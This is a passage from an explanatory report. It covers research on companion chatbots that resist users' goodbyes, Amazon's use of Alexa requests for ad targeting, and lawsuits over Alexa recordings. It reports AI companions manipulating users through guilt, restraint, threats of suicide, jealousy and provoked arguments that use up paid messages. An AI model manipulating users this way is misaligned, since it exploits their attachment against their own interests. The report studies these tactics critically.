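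In the second experiment, it made no difference whether the earlier conversation lasted five minutes or 15. Fear of missing out therefore doesn't depend on attachment. Guilt might depend on it, since people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met, but nobody in these experiments had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes.

### When manipulation makes people want to quit

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. After a neutral goodbye, the average was 46 out of 100. It was 74 when the chatbot restrained the user, 70 when it claimed to need them and 60 when it pressed for an answer. These tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app.

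Fear of missing out had no such drawback. It scored 43, not clearly different from the neutral goodbye, although it had kept people talking longest. De Freitas suggested to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting this tactic. His own data are slightly less worrying. Participants did rate the tactic as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold that against the app. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites other research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still said it had influenced them.

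Based on these results, a maker interested only in profit would drop the pleading and keep the messages that play on fear of missing out. De Freitas came close to recommending this when he told the Harvard Gazette that apps should reconsider the tactics, or at least "consider maybe only using some of them". In the audit, fear of missing out appeared in only about 6% of the five apps' replies, so if the makers were looking for the most profitable mix of tactics, they don't seem to have found it.

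Reading two lines from an imaginary app is a weak test of who would really quit, because it is easy to say you would leave a companion you have never had. An attached user might forgive the same message or find it far more upsetting.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people who were much more involved. They spent about an hour interviewing each of 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen then shared screenshots in response to diary prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. The researchers looked for recurring themes in this material and grouped the chatbots' behaviour into three categories.

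One category of technique, called manufacturing intimacy, includes chatbots proposing a romance, agreeing with everything and claiming to be real. Another, fostering co-dependency, includes asking for reassurance, promising always to be there and ending every message with a question. The last, violating boundaries, includes jealousy, unwanted sexual content and provoked arguments.

Many of these behaviours begin long before a user tries to leave. A student told her companion she was going to see other people, and it encouraged her but added that she would always have it. When she later decided to delete the app, its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character, and it threatened to kill itself. She said this frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person.

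Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The term is useful because it also covers tactics that work before a user tries to leave, such as a chatbot acting insecure, which can keep a user reassuring it for an evening.

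The clearest link to money comes from one participant, whose app limited her free messages each day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she had to win him back. "You'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." This could plausibly turn attachment into revenue, but it is one user's experience of one app. She couldn't know whether the maker had planned the quarrels, and an argument uses up messages no matter who starts it.

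The study shows that these things happen and how they feel, but not how often they happen, because the researchers recruited people through online communities, including some who had posted publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which screenshots to share.

### Do makers intend it?

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their evidence is what the chatbots wrote, which doesn't show whether anyone decided on this behavior, or who. De Freitas and colleagues leave that question open.

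A maker might instruct a chatbot to discourage goodbyes. But language models learn from human writing, in which lovers and friends often protest when somebody leaves, so a model playing a lover may do the same without being told to. A maker could also train its model to favour replies that led to longer conversations. The model would then learn whatever tactics prolonged conversations, including guilt, even if nobody had asked for them.

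Some evidence suggests that companions can become clingy without their makers planning it. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. One ChatGPT companion told a tired student it was worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI seems unlikely to have written that line, and the romantic role-play probably prompted it. *AI Watchdog* also cites the DarkBench benchmark, in which roughly half of conversations across 14 models contained dark patterns, though not all of these were attempts to keep users from leaving.

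A developer who instructs a companion to be curious and caring may also make it pushy without meaning to. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion that followed hidden conversational goals. Some felt "pushed" when it kept asking how something had made them feel.

However, clinginess is avoidable, since the audit's rates ranged from 0% to 59% across apps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with vulnerable users and found that GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. These differences probably reflect product choices, but they could also come from the underlying models or, on apps with many characters, from whoever wrote the character.

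In the Prime case, the FTC had internal documents and could point to a simpler cancellation process that Amazon had allegedly tested and abandoned. Better evidence about a companion app would similarly include the instructions given to the model, the target it was trained on and the results of any tests on goodbye messages. If a maker removed the clingy replies, saw conversations get shorter and put the replies back, that would be strong evidence that they were deliberate.

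Outsiders could gather some evidence without those documents by running the same underlying model with and without an app's instructions, or by telling a maker about the problem and repeating the audit six months later. Makers now have less excuse for not knowing about the problem, because they can test for it themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes an automated test for "engagement hooks" such as cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence.

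Whether these techniques count as dark patterns depends on the definition. *DECEPTICON* (2025) requires an intention to deceive or manipulate, while Rauh and colleagues use a definition that disregards intent. The broader definition makes more sense for protecting users, who lose the same time whatever the maker intended, but intent matters more for deciding how much to blame the maker.

### Speakers, robots and toys

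All these studies concern chatbots in apps and on websites. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out assistants such as Alexa, which they described as neutral and transactional. That description fit the old Alexa but fits Alexa+ less well. No one appears to have published an audit of how Alexa+ or any other smart speaker responds when a user says goodbye.

The closest evidence on physical products comes from toys. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four: a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots (Data Privacy + Security Insider). Two of them sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Curio, which makes the rocket, said it was working to address PIRG's concerns, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

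In January 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko, one of the robot brands PIRG had tested, to a Senate hearing. She complained that it told children "please don't go!" and "take me with you" (Education Week, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media, argues that some AI toys use subscriptions to exploit attachment. In its poll, 56% of parents said they didn't want an AI toy to be a companion to their child.

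These reports show that a talking toy can use the same techniques as the apps on users who are much less able to recognize them. They don't show how often toys do this, and none of the toys comes from a large retailer or advertising company.

An audit of a smart speaker would need a different design, because people often end a conversation by saying "stop" or walking off. Researchers could record how often Alexa+ asks another question after completing a request, how long it keeps listening, and how it replies when someone asks to cancel Prime. They could then compare those replies with its replies when someone cancels a kitchen timer.

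## How conversation at home becomes advertising data

Suppose a woman says, "Alexa, add cat food to my shopping list," and then remarks, as she might to a companion, that the cat has barely eaten since her mother died. Both sentences go to Amazon's servers in the same way, but there is much better evidence that the shopping request, which is obviously useful to a shop, leads to advertisements.

### One request, step by step

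The table follows her words from the speaker to an advertisement, mainly using Amazon's own descriptions.

| Step | Who holds the data | What she can see | What she can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | The speaker | A blue light once it starts streaming | Nothing, as the speaker hasn't stored anything |
| Recording | Amazon | Playback in the Alexa app | Any recording, by hand or automatically after 3 or 18 months |
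| Transcript | Amazon, and sometimes an outside developer | The text in the Alexa app | Amazon's copy only |
| Account record | Amazon | Her lists, orders and saved notes | Many items, but separately from the recording |
| Inferred interest | Amazon | A file, if she requests her data | All her interests together, but not a single one |
| Advertising auction | Amazon and other advertising companies | The winning advertisement | Cookies in her own browser |

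The audio stream includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that with Follow Up Mode on, Alexa sometimes treats a remark to someone else in the room as another request. The woman may therefore have been talking to her sister. A button on the speaker cuts the power to its microphones.

She can also tell Amazon not to save her recordings. Amazon then deletes each recording after processing it but keeps the transcript for 30 days after her last exchange in that chat, according to its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. If she chooses this setting, she loses voice ID, which tells members of a household apart. Amazon also has people review what it calls an extremely small sample of exchanges, to correct Alexa's mistakes.

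Outside developers write apps for Alexa, called skills, and may receive the text of a request but not the recording. If a user doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several and pick the one that seems best able to answer. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass on relevant details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a music skill making a holiday playlist receives details of the user's conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches. Deleting the transcript at Amazon doesn't delete the developer's copy.

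The account record can outlast both the recording and the transcript, so a note that a user's mother has died might remain after the user deletes both. Amazon may also keep a summary of a document that a user shared with Alexa and then deleted.

An inferred interest, such as "pet supplies", is a guess about someone's tastes or needs, drawn from their behaviour and used to target advertising. Amazon lists these guesses in a spreadsheet that users receive only if they request a copy of their advertising data. The download also lists advertisers that include the user in their target audience.

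The last step, showing the woman an advertisement, often happens on another company's website. As a page loads, software offers the page's advertising space to several companies, which bid for it almost instantly. They may recognise her browser and bid more if they think she owns a cat. She sees the winning advertisement but not the bids or the reasons for them. Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* confirms that the company shows personalised advertisements on other companies' sites as well as its own.

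Opting out of personalised advertisements on Alexa takes more than one setting. The Alexa setting for Amazon's interest-based advertisements doesn't cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when the user operates those services through Alexa. A separate setting covers advertisements from skill developers and radio stations, and Amazon relies on them to respect it. Amazon may still make personalised recommendations to someone who has turned off personalised advertisements.

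### How researchers audited Alexa

Outsiders can't see Amazon infer interests from Alexa requests, so in *Your Echos are Heard*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) controlled what the speakers heard and then looked for changes in the advertisements. The final version appeared in 2023 as *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*.

The researchers created nine fictional users, or personas, each with its own Echo, Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Each persona had one interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each one, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and had a synthetic voice speak the sample commands. A tenth persona, the control, had an Echo but installed no skills and gave no commands.

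All ten personas visited 200 popular websites whose advertising software reveals bids to the visitor's browser, in six rounds before they used their skills and 25 afterwards. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so consistently higher bids for one persona suggest that information about it has reached the advertising system. Bids also vary with the day, the website and many other factors, so the researchers collected bids for all the personas at the same time and for the same advertising spaces on the same sites.

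Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did. The table gives the median bid per thousand ad views after use, and the interests Amazon disclosed when the researchers asked for each persona's data.

| Persona | Median bid | Clearly above control? | Interests Amazon disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 0.156 | Yes | None |
| Religion & Spirituality | 0.120 | Yes | None |
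| Connected Car | 0.099 | Yes | None |
| Dating | 0.099 | Yes | None |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 0.099 | Yes | None |
| Fashion & Style | 0.090 | Yes | Fashion, beauty, video |
| Smart Home | 0.071 | No | Electronics, DIY, kitchen, pet supplies |
| Wine & Beverages | 0.065 | No | None |
| Health & Fitness | 0.057 | No | Electronics, DIY |
| Control | 0.030 | – | None |

For the six personas with clearly higher bids, a randomly chosen bid would be higher than a random control bid about 66% to 71% of the time, which is a moderate difference. The study's best-known figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more, is much more dramatic because it compares the highest bids for the Health & Fitness persona with the control's average. That persona's median bid was less than twice the control's, and the overall difference between its bids and the control's could have been due to chance. If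 the bids were in dollars, 30 times the control's average was still less than half a cent per view.

The interests Amazon disclosed also do not match the advertisers' bids well. Amazon disclosed interests for three personas, and only one of them drew clearly higher bids. Five other personas drew clearly higher bids but had no disclosed interests. Amazon's files may have been incomplete, since after a later request it returned no interest file for five of the ten personas. Advertisers may also have been responding to something other than Amazon's interest categories.

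Advertisers may have paid more for any account that was in use. The control never spoke to Alexa, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an interest in pets from the effect of using an Echo. A second control that only asked for the time would have helped. Each persona was also a single account, so an oddity in one account could be mistaken for an effect of its interest, although this is less likely because there was no clear difference before the skills were used.

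The advertisements themselves offer a little evidence of targeting by topic. The researchers collected 20,210 advertisements and examined by hand those from Amazon or the companies behind the installed skills. Amazon's advertisements for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, all for the Health & Fitness persona, which had an air-quality skill. But a particular set of Kindle advertisements appeared only for the religious persona, and they had no apparent connection with its skills.

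Amazon is the most likely source of the information behind the higher bids. Every skill that loaded communicated with Amazon, while only 31 of the 450 skills contacted outside companies such as podcast advertising services. The Navigation persona's skills contacted only Amazon, yet that persona still drew clearly higher bids.

### The 41 advertisers and 247 other companies

Advertising companies recognise a browser by a cookie, a small file containing an identifying number. Each company gives the same browser a different number, so two companies have to match their numbers to know they are dealing with the same person. This is called cookie syncing.

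Iqbal and colleagues found that 41 companies synced their cookies with Amazon, and that these companies also synced with 247 others. The 41 sent their cookie ID numbers to Amazon, but the researchers never saw Amazon send its own in return, so the study doesn't show that all 288 companies received information from Alexa. The researchers found the same one-way pattern in older data from a different study, so it seems to be an ordinary feature of web advertising. Syncing makes it easier for companies to share information about a person, but it doesn't reveal what they shared.

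The researchers looked for signs of sharing by comparing the 41 partners' bids with those of other advertisers. The partners' average bid was higher for six of the nine personas, but it was also three times as high for the control, which had told Alexa nothing, so the partners may simply bid more for everyone.

### Why higher bids don't mean Amazon sold recordings

A bid can rise without any recording leaving Amazon. A pet food company could ask Amazon to show its advertisement to people interested in pets, and Amazon could then bid more on the company's behalf to show it to the woman. The company would pay for access to her without learning her name or what she said. This gives Amazon a commercial reason to keep the recording to itself, because other companies then have to keep buying that access from Amazon.

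The audit also mainly covered metadata, or records of which skills a persona installed and used. The Echos encrypted their traffic, so the researchers could see where it went but not what it contained. They found no skill maker targeting its own users with advertisements on the web, which suggests that Amazon may not have been sharing data with skill makers for this purpose.

The audit is therefore good evidence that using Alexa influenced advertising outside Alexa. It gives no evidence that Amazon sold recordings or transcripts, though it couldn't have detected every private transfer between companies' servers.

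### What Amazon admitted

Amazon confirmed part of the finding in 2022. A spokesperson said that if someone orders paper towels or plays a song through Alexa, "the record of that purchase or song play may inform relevant ads" on Amazon and other sites. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say* reports that Amazon objected to the researchers' broader conclusion about advertising across the web. *Amazon Uses Alexa to Target Ads* (2022) quotes the company's defense of the practice, that "the best advertising is tailored to customers' interests".

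The first version of the audit said the practice seemed inconsistent with Amazon's public statements, and a class action over it followed within two months, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022). The final version reports that Amazon then changed its Alexa privacy pages to disclose that it uses Alexa interactions to target advertising, a statement the researchers had not found there before. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny prompted the change.

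The current wording covers more than the 2022 reply did. The spokesperson's examples were an order and a song, both of which leave an ordinary customer record. In Amazon's current FAQs, a cooking-utensil advertisement follows a request for recipe ideas, which may not lead to a purchase.

### Which requests become interests

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) was a larger audit that tested Alexa's built-in functions instead of outside skills. It ran 1,171 experiments on Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri over 20 months. Two of its researchers had also worked on the first audit, so the teams weren't fully independent.

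For Alexa, the researchers chose seven interests, including pet supplies, books and beauty, and used ten new accounts for each. They played recordings of general queries, which were requests for facts, and of commands, such as adding a product to a shopping list. The commands produced the expected interest label every time, after an average of 7.7 days, while the general queries produced no labels. Doing the same things on Amazon's website gave the same result at about the same speed.

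This result is much clearer than the one from the bids, and it suggests that Amazon treated a spoken shopping command much like a click when assigning labels. The woman's cat food would probably have led Amazon to give her the "pet supplies" label in a little over a week. Her remark about her mother probably wouldn't have led to a label, since even direct questions about pets didn't. However, the researchers didn't test personal remarks.

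Talking to Google Assistant didn't produce any interest labels, but it did change Google's guesses about users' lives. After a set of suitable questions, Google correctly labelled 80% of the "renter" accounts and 70% of the "married" ones, but it never identified a parent. Of 200 new accounts, 195 carried the labels "homeowner" and "not a parent" before anyone had used them, so a profile can contain guesses that look confident but are based on little evidence. The researchers found no labels produced by Siri, even though Apple's policy allows for them.

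After the researchers turned off Amazon's interest-based advertisements and deleted the accounts' data from its advertising systems, they saw only generic advertisements over the following four weeks. Google users could also correct individual labels, whereas Amazon users could only add their own or opt out completely.

The audit's main weakness is that it relies on what the companies chose to disclose. A label missing from Amazon's file could still exist elsewhere, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. Amazon's recipe example suggests either that questions can affect advertising without producing a visible label or that the company's practice has changed since the audit.

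Both audits tested the old Alexa, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Alexa+. The method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could tell Alexa+ about a bereavement on one set of new accounts, talk about the weather on another, and compare the two sets' interest files and advertisements.

### The patent on voice and emotion

In October 2018 Amazon obtained a US patent called *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*. It describes software that would listen for signs of a sore throat, or of emotions such as sadness and boredom, and choose content to match. In the patent's example, a user coughs and sniffles while telling Alexa she is hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup and, when she declines, offers to order cough drops.

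A patent lets a company stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't show that the company uses the invention. Large technology companies patent many things they never build. Amazon's patent does show that somebody there thought the sound of a person's voice could be worth money to a shop and described how to use it.

Weak evidence suggests that Amazon does not currently use voice recordings directly to target advertisements. Iqbal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it did not, although it had patented the idea, but they relied on a 2018 newspaper article and didn't test the claim. Neither audit could have detected such targeting by comparing voices, since one used a synthetic voice and the other used recordings of a single researcher.

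Amazon has some of the technology. Users can set certain Echo devices to respond to coughing or snoring with an automatic action, such as turning on a light. Amazon says this detection happens on the device and sends no audio to the cloud. The feature doesn't show that Amazon uses coughs to choose advertisements. To test this directly, researchers could have an actor give the same commands in a healthy voice on one account and a hoarse voice on another, then check whether only the second account started receiving advertisements for cough drops.

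### Fewer voice settings and more cameras

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker transcribe speech itself and send Amazon only the text. Newsday reported that Amazon told these customers it was dropping the option because Alexa's new generative AI features depend on cloud processing. *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* (Paul, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said it was concentrating on the privacy tools that customers used most.

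Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the setting, but it worked on only three models, and only in the United States with the device set to English. Most customers couldn't have chosen it, so the figure is poor evidence of how many would have liked to. Amazon moved those who had been using it to "Don't save recordings", which relies on Amazon to delete the audio after receiving it.

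The loss matters to anyone worried about leaks, strangers reviewing recordings or what a voice reveals, but it matters less for advertising. Amazon received the text of requests even under the old setting, and the words "cat food" are enough to put someone in a pet category.

Cameras add information that nobody has said aloud. Amazon's newest Echo Studio has a camera that can recognise cereal, which is its only difference from the 2025 model, still on sale, according to Kerns (2026) in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*. The 2025 model costs $30 less, so buyers of this speaker can easily avoid the camera. On two of the 2025 Echo Show models, which have screens, the camera is on by default, according to Amazon's *Enable or Disable the Camera on Your Echo Show 8*.

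Echo devices with cameras also send Amazon certain "events", such as a person coming near or facing the screen. Amazon says it uses these to improve its services and personalise what users see. It doesn't mention advertising in its explanation of the cameras. A camera that can identify cereal could presumably also identify a pram or a walking frame, but there is no evidence that Amazon looks for such objects in people's kitchens to target advertising.

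### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been more explicit. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. The change didn't initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used Meta AI couldn't opt out of the change.

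Meta states in its policy that it will treat conversations with Meta AI as a source of information about people's interests, even when they contain no order or shopping list. This is the clearest case of a large advertising company saying it will do so. The policy doesn't show how much a chat changes what someone sees.

Meta said it would not target advertising using conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. This protects users if its software recognises those subjects reliably. But much of what people confide is about other things. A man who says he has nobody to spend Christmas with, for example, hasn't mentioned a medical condition or a belief. Meta decides whether loneliness counts as health, and users can't easily check how it has classified their chats.

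### What emotional disclosure adds to a profile

Shopping history records decisions people have already made. It may show that a woman bought a suitcase, but not whether she is going on holiday or leaving her husband. She might mention the reason in conversation weeks before she buys anything, which could let an advertiser reach her while she is still deciding what she needs.

People also talk about worries that have never led to a purchase, such as losing a job, and about other people. When the woman talks about her mother's death, the conversation also concerns her sister, who never agreed to Amazon's terms.

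Iqbal and colleagues note that recordings can reveal a speaker's age, health, mood and confidence, while transcripts can expose private conversations. Even a record that someone opened a health-related skill can be sensitive. A maker could exploit emotional disclosures using the words alone, without the voice analysis described in Amazon's patent.

Attachment could lead people to share more personal information, though perhaps not much more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a chatbot's warmth made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. But someone who talks to a companion every evening for years will reveal a great deal, even if its warmth adds little to any one conversation.

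The value of all this to advertisers is easy to overestimate. A company selling cat food mainly wants to know who has a cat, and it can learn that better from a shopping list than from a confession. Shopping history can also be intimate, for example when it includes a pregnancy test. Emotional information is probably most valuable for selling products that promise relief, such as sleep aids, dating services, gambling and loans, and targeted advertisements for these products could also do the most harm.

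Moods also pass quickly. In the 2024 audit, Amazon's labels took about a week to appear. If its advertising systems were equally slow, they couldn't have used what someone said on a bad evening to choose the ads they saw that night. An assistant that recommends a product during the same conversation doesn't need to wait for a label.

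## Legal disputes over smart speaker recordings

Users and regulators have taken Amazon to court several times over what it does with Alexa recordings. The outcomes have usually depended on what Amazon had told its customers.

### What each kind of claim has to prove

A deception claim alleges that a company misled people about something that mattered to them. The FTC can bring one under a federal law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without showing that any customer lost anything. A private user has to prove more. Under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act, which applies to Amazon's registered Alexa customers, the user must show an unfair or deceptive practice in trade that affects the public interest, and an injury to their business or property that wouldn't have happened without the deception. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to deceive, only that the practice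 could mislead a substantial part of the public.

Claims of unlawful recording rely on wiretap laws. Federal law bans intentionally intercepting a spoken communication, but it allows recording by a participant or by someone who has one participant's consent. Some states, including Washington, require everyone's consent.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know that such children use them. Companies must notify parents, get their consent, keep a child's data no longer than reasonably necessary and delete it on request. A company can break these rules without misleading anyone. Parents can't sue under the act, so they depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to enforce it.

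### The 2023 case over children's recordings

In May 2023 the Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles with their names, birth dates and genders. By default, Amazon kept recordings of children and adults indefinitely. Amazon said it kept the children's recordings to respond to their requests, let parents review the recordings and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The department argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that the other two reasons didn't justify keeping a child's voice forever.

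The department also alleged that Amazon didn't delete recordings as promised. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the user's screen along with the play button, so the user had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had it. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

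Amazon introduced its automatic deletion setting in September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information. The timing suggests that the investigation prompted the change.

Amazon settled for a $25 million civil penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) states that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the company publicly disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied violating the law. No court tested the evidence. The penalty equals about three hours of Amazon's advertising revenue at the current rate, so the changes the order required probably mattered more than the money.

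Amazon must now delete the data from child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. When users ask Amazon to delete recordings, it must delete the transcripts too. It may not use deleted data to create or improve a model or other "data product", a term that includes inferences about people. But this ban doesn't cover products Amazon made before deleting the data, so it can keep using a speech model trained on a child's voice after deleting the recording.

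Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement that COPPA doesn't allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The settlement achieved less than his statement suggests. The case also wasn't about advertising, because the only use of the recordings that the Justice Department alleged was to improve Amazon's products.

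### How often Alexa wakes by mistake

The private case *Garner v. Amazon* centres on false wakes. Kaeli Garner and other people who lived with Alexa devices sued Amazon in 2021, alleging that it had recorded conversations they never meant Alexa to hear. They presented evidence of an average of one to three false wakes per device per month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

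The order, dated 31 March 2026, also contains two error rates, about one per million decisions and about one in every 100 recordings. A device decides around 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, so one error per million decisions would mean 2.4 false wakes a month, which is within the plaintiffs' range. If those were 1% of all recordings, the device would make about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a household. Both rates can be right, but the second better indicates what share of the recordings Amazon stores was never intended for it.

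The plaintiffs also put the total number of false wakes since Alexa's launch in the hundreds of millions, which seems too low. Plaintiffs in a different case said there were more than 40 million Alexa devices in the United States in 2022. At one to three false wakes per device each month, that would mean 40 million to 120 million a month. The plaintiffs' total may cover only some customers or some years.

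Judge Robert Lasnik pointed out that a household with a family member called Alexa, or with a Lexus, might have false wakes every day. People at Amazon internally described false wakes as "exceedingly rare", but the company decided not to publicly call them "very rare" because most users would eventually experience one.

### Why the deception claim failed

Lasnik had already dismissed the wiretap claims of people who had registered a device because he found that they had consented to recording, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). Their deception claim did better at first, and in July 2025 he allowed a nationwide class of registered users to pursue it. Their lawyers argued that Amazon had deceived them by recording them without a wake word, then storing those recordings indefinitely and profiting from them without paying the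 users, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*.

The March 2026 order ended that claim, unless the plaintiffs can revive it. Lasnik found that Amazon had told customers about false wakes when they registered, and that its FAQs had explained since 2014 that a recording includes a little sound from before the wake word. He saw no deception where a company's disclosures "do not conceal but instead contemplate" the practice. Amazon hadn't published its false-wake rate, but it had said nothing misleading about the rate to customers. Lasnik accepted that a company could bury an important fact where many buyers would miss it, but he thought Amazon's FAQs were easy to find and clearly written.

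The judge was less sure about two other complaints. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people about deletion and, before 2019, about keeping and using false-wake recordings. The plaintiffs still lost, because none of them said they had tried to delete a recording, and Amazon produced undisputed evidence that no human had reviewed their false-wake recordings.

The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik was willing to assume that this was an injury, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so they couldn't show that those disclosures had caused their loss.

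Very few customers could win under this reasoning. A clear disclosure protects Amazon even if the customer never reads it, because deception depends on what a reasonable customer could have learned. A customer also can't blame a misleading disclosure for a loss without having read it, because causation depends on what happened to that particular customer. Each rule makes sense, but together they require a plaintiff who studied Amazon's terms, believed something false in them and suffered a loss as a result, and hardly anyone studies a speaker's terms. The FTC could challenge the same deletion practice without finding such a plaintiff.

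On 15 April 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lasnik to reinstate the class claim, arguing that he had ignored evidence against his finding that Amazon's disclosures were clear. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling since.

### The wiretap claims that remain

People who live with an Alexa device but didn't register it have a better argument, because they never agreed to Amazon's terms. But Judge Lasnik refused to let them sue as a class in 2025 because they had no method for working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). After the March 2026 order, only three individuals' claims were left.

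| Plaintiff | Who registered the device | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lorlie Tesoriero (Washington) | Her husband | Federal claim over false wakes, and a state claim for those before she sued |
| Ricky Babani (Florida) | Someone else | Federal claim over false wakes, and a state claim |
| Caron Watkins (Maryland) | Someone else | Federal claim over false wakes, and a state claim |
| Michael McNealy (New Hampshire) | His wife, for both of them | Nothing |
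| Kaeli Garner and Ronald Johnson | They did | Nothing |

McNealy lost because he had bought the device with his wife and let her set it up on his behalf, which bound him to the terms she accepted. Tesoriero's husband seems to have bought theirs without involving her. Amazon argued that its terms cover everyone who uses Alexa under the registered customer's account, but Lasnik wouldn't hold the remaining plaintiffs to a contract someone else had accepted. He added that the existence of Amazon's policies "somewhere on the internet" didn't show that Tesoriero knew about them.

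He treated commands differently from false wakes. When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon is a party to the conversation under federal law, and under Washington law the speaker consents to recording by choosing to use a device that needs to record them. In a false wake, the device records people who were talking only to each other.

Amazon could still win. The federal law covers only intentional interception, and false wakes are mistakes, although Amazon knew when it sold the devices that they would account for about one recording in 100. Some clips may also be too short or garbled to count as conversations under Washington law, and the court would have to examine them one by one.

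This distinction does little to help someone who confides in Alexa on purpose. A woman who tells her sister that their mother has died may have a wiretap claim if the speaker wakes by mistake, but she almost certainly has none if she tells Alexa because she wants comfort. Attachment leads people to confide in the device more, so wiretap law gives them the least protection for the disclosures a companion product is most likely to encourage.

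### Gray v. Amazon and advertising

Two Alexa owners, James Gray and Scott Horton, sued Amazon in June 2022, soon after researchers published their audit of Alexa and advertising. They argued that the audit contradicted what Amazon's spokespeople had told reporters in 2017, 2018 and 2019, that the company did not use voice recordings for targeted advertising.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2023) dismissed the case without deciding whether Amazon used voice data for advertising. Judge Barbara Rothstein assumed that it did and found that its policies allowed it. She had to combine several passages to reach that conclusion. Alexa's terms of use incorporate Amazon's general privacy notice, which lists voice recordings as an example of personal information and states elsewhere that Amazon uses personal information to show interest-based advertisements. A customer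 who read these passages together could work out that Amazon reserved the right to use recordings for advertising, but not whether it did so.

Amazon denied this, telling the court, as it had told the press in 2022, that it used only records of transactions. Its lawyers could therefore argue that the privacy notice had disclosed a practice the company said it didn't engage in. Broad wording helps a company because it covers whatever the company is doing now and much that it might do later.

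In *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in an unpublished decision that doesn't set a precedent. The public denials didn't help Gray and Horton because they never claimed to have seen or heard them before buying their devices. They also lost under a Washington law against using a person's voice in advertising. The judges read that law as protecting a distinctive voice, like a singer's in a commercial, and not what someone says.

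The two Amazon users asked for a new hearing, warning that the ruling would encourage companies to write vague disclosures. The court denied their request, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*. They seem to me right about the incentive, though Amazon later made its Alexa pages more explicit about advertising.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

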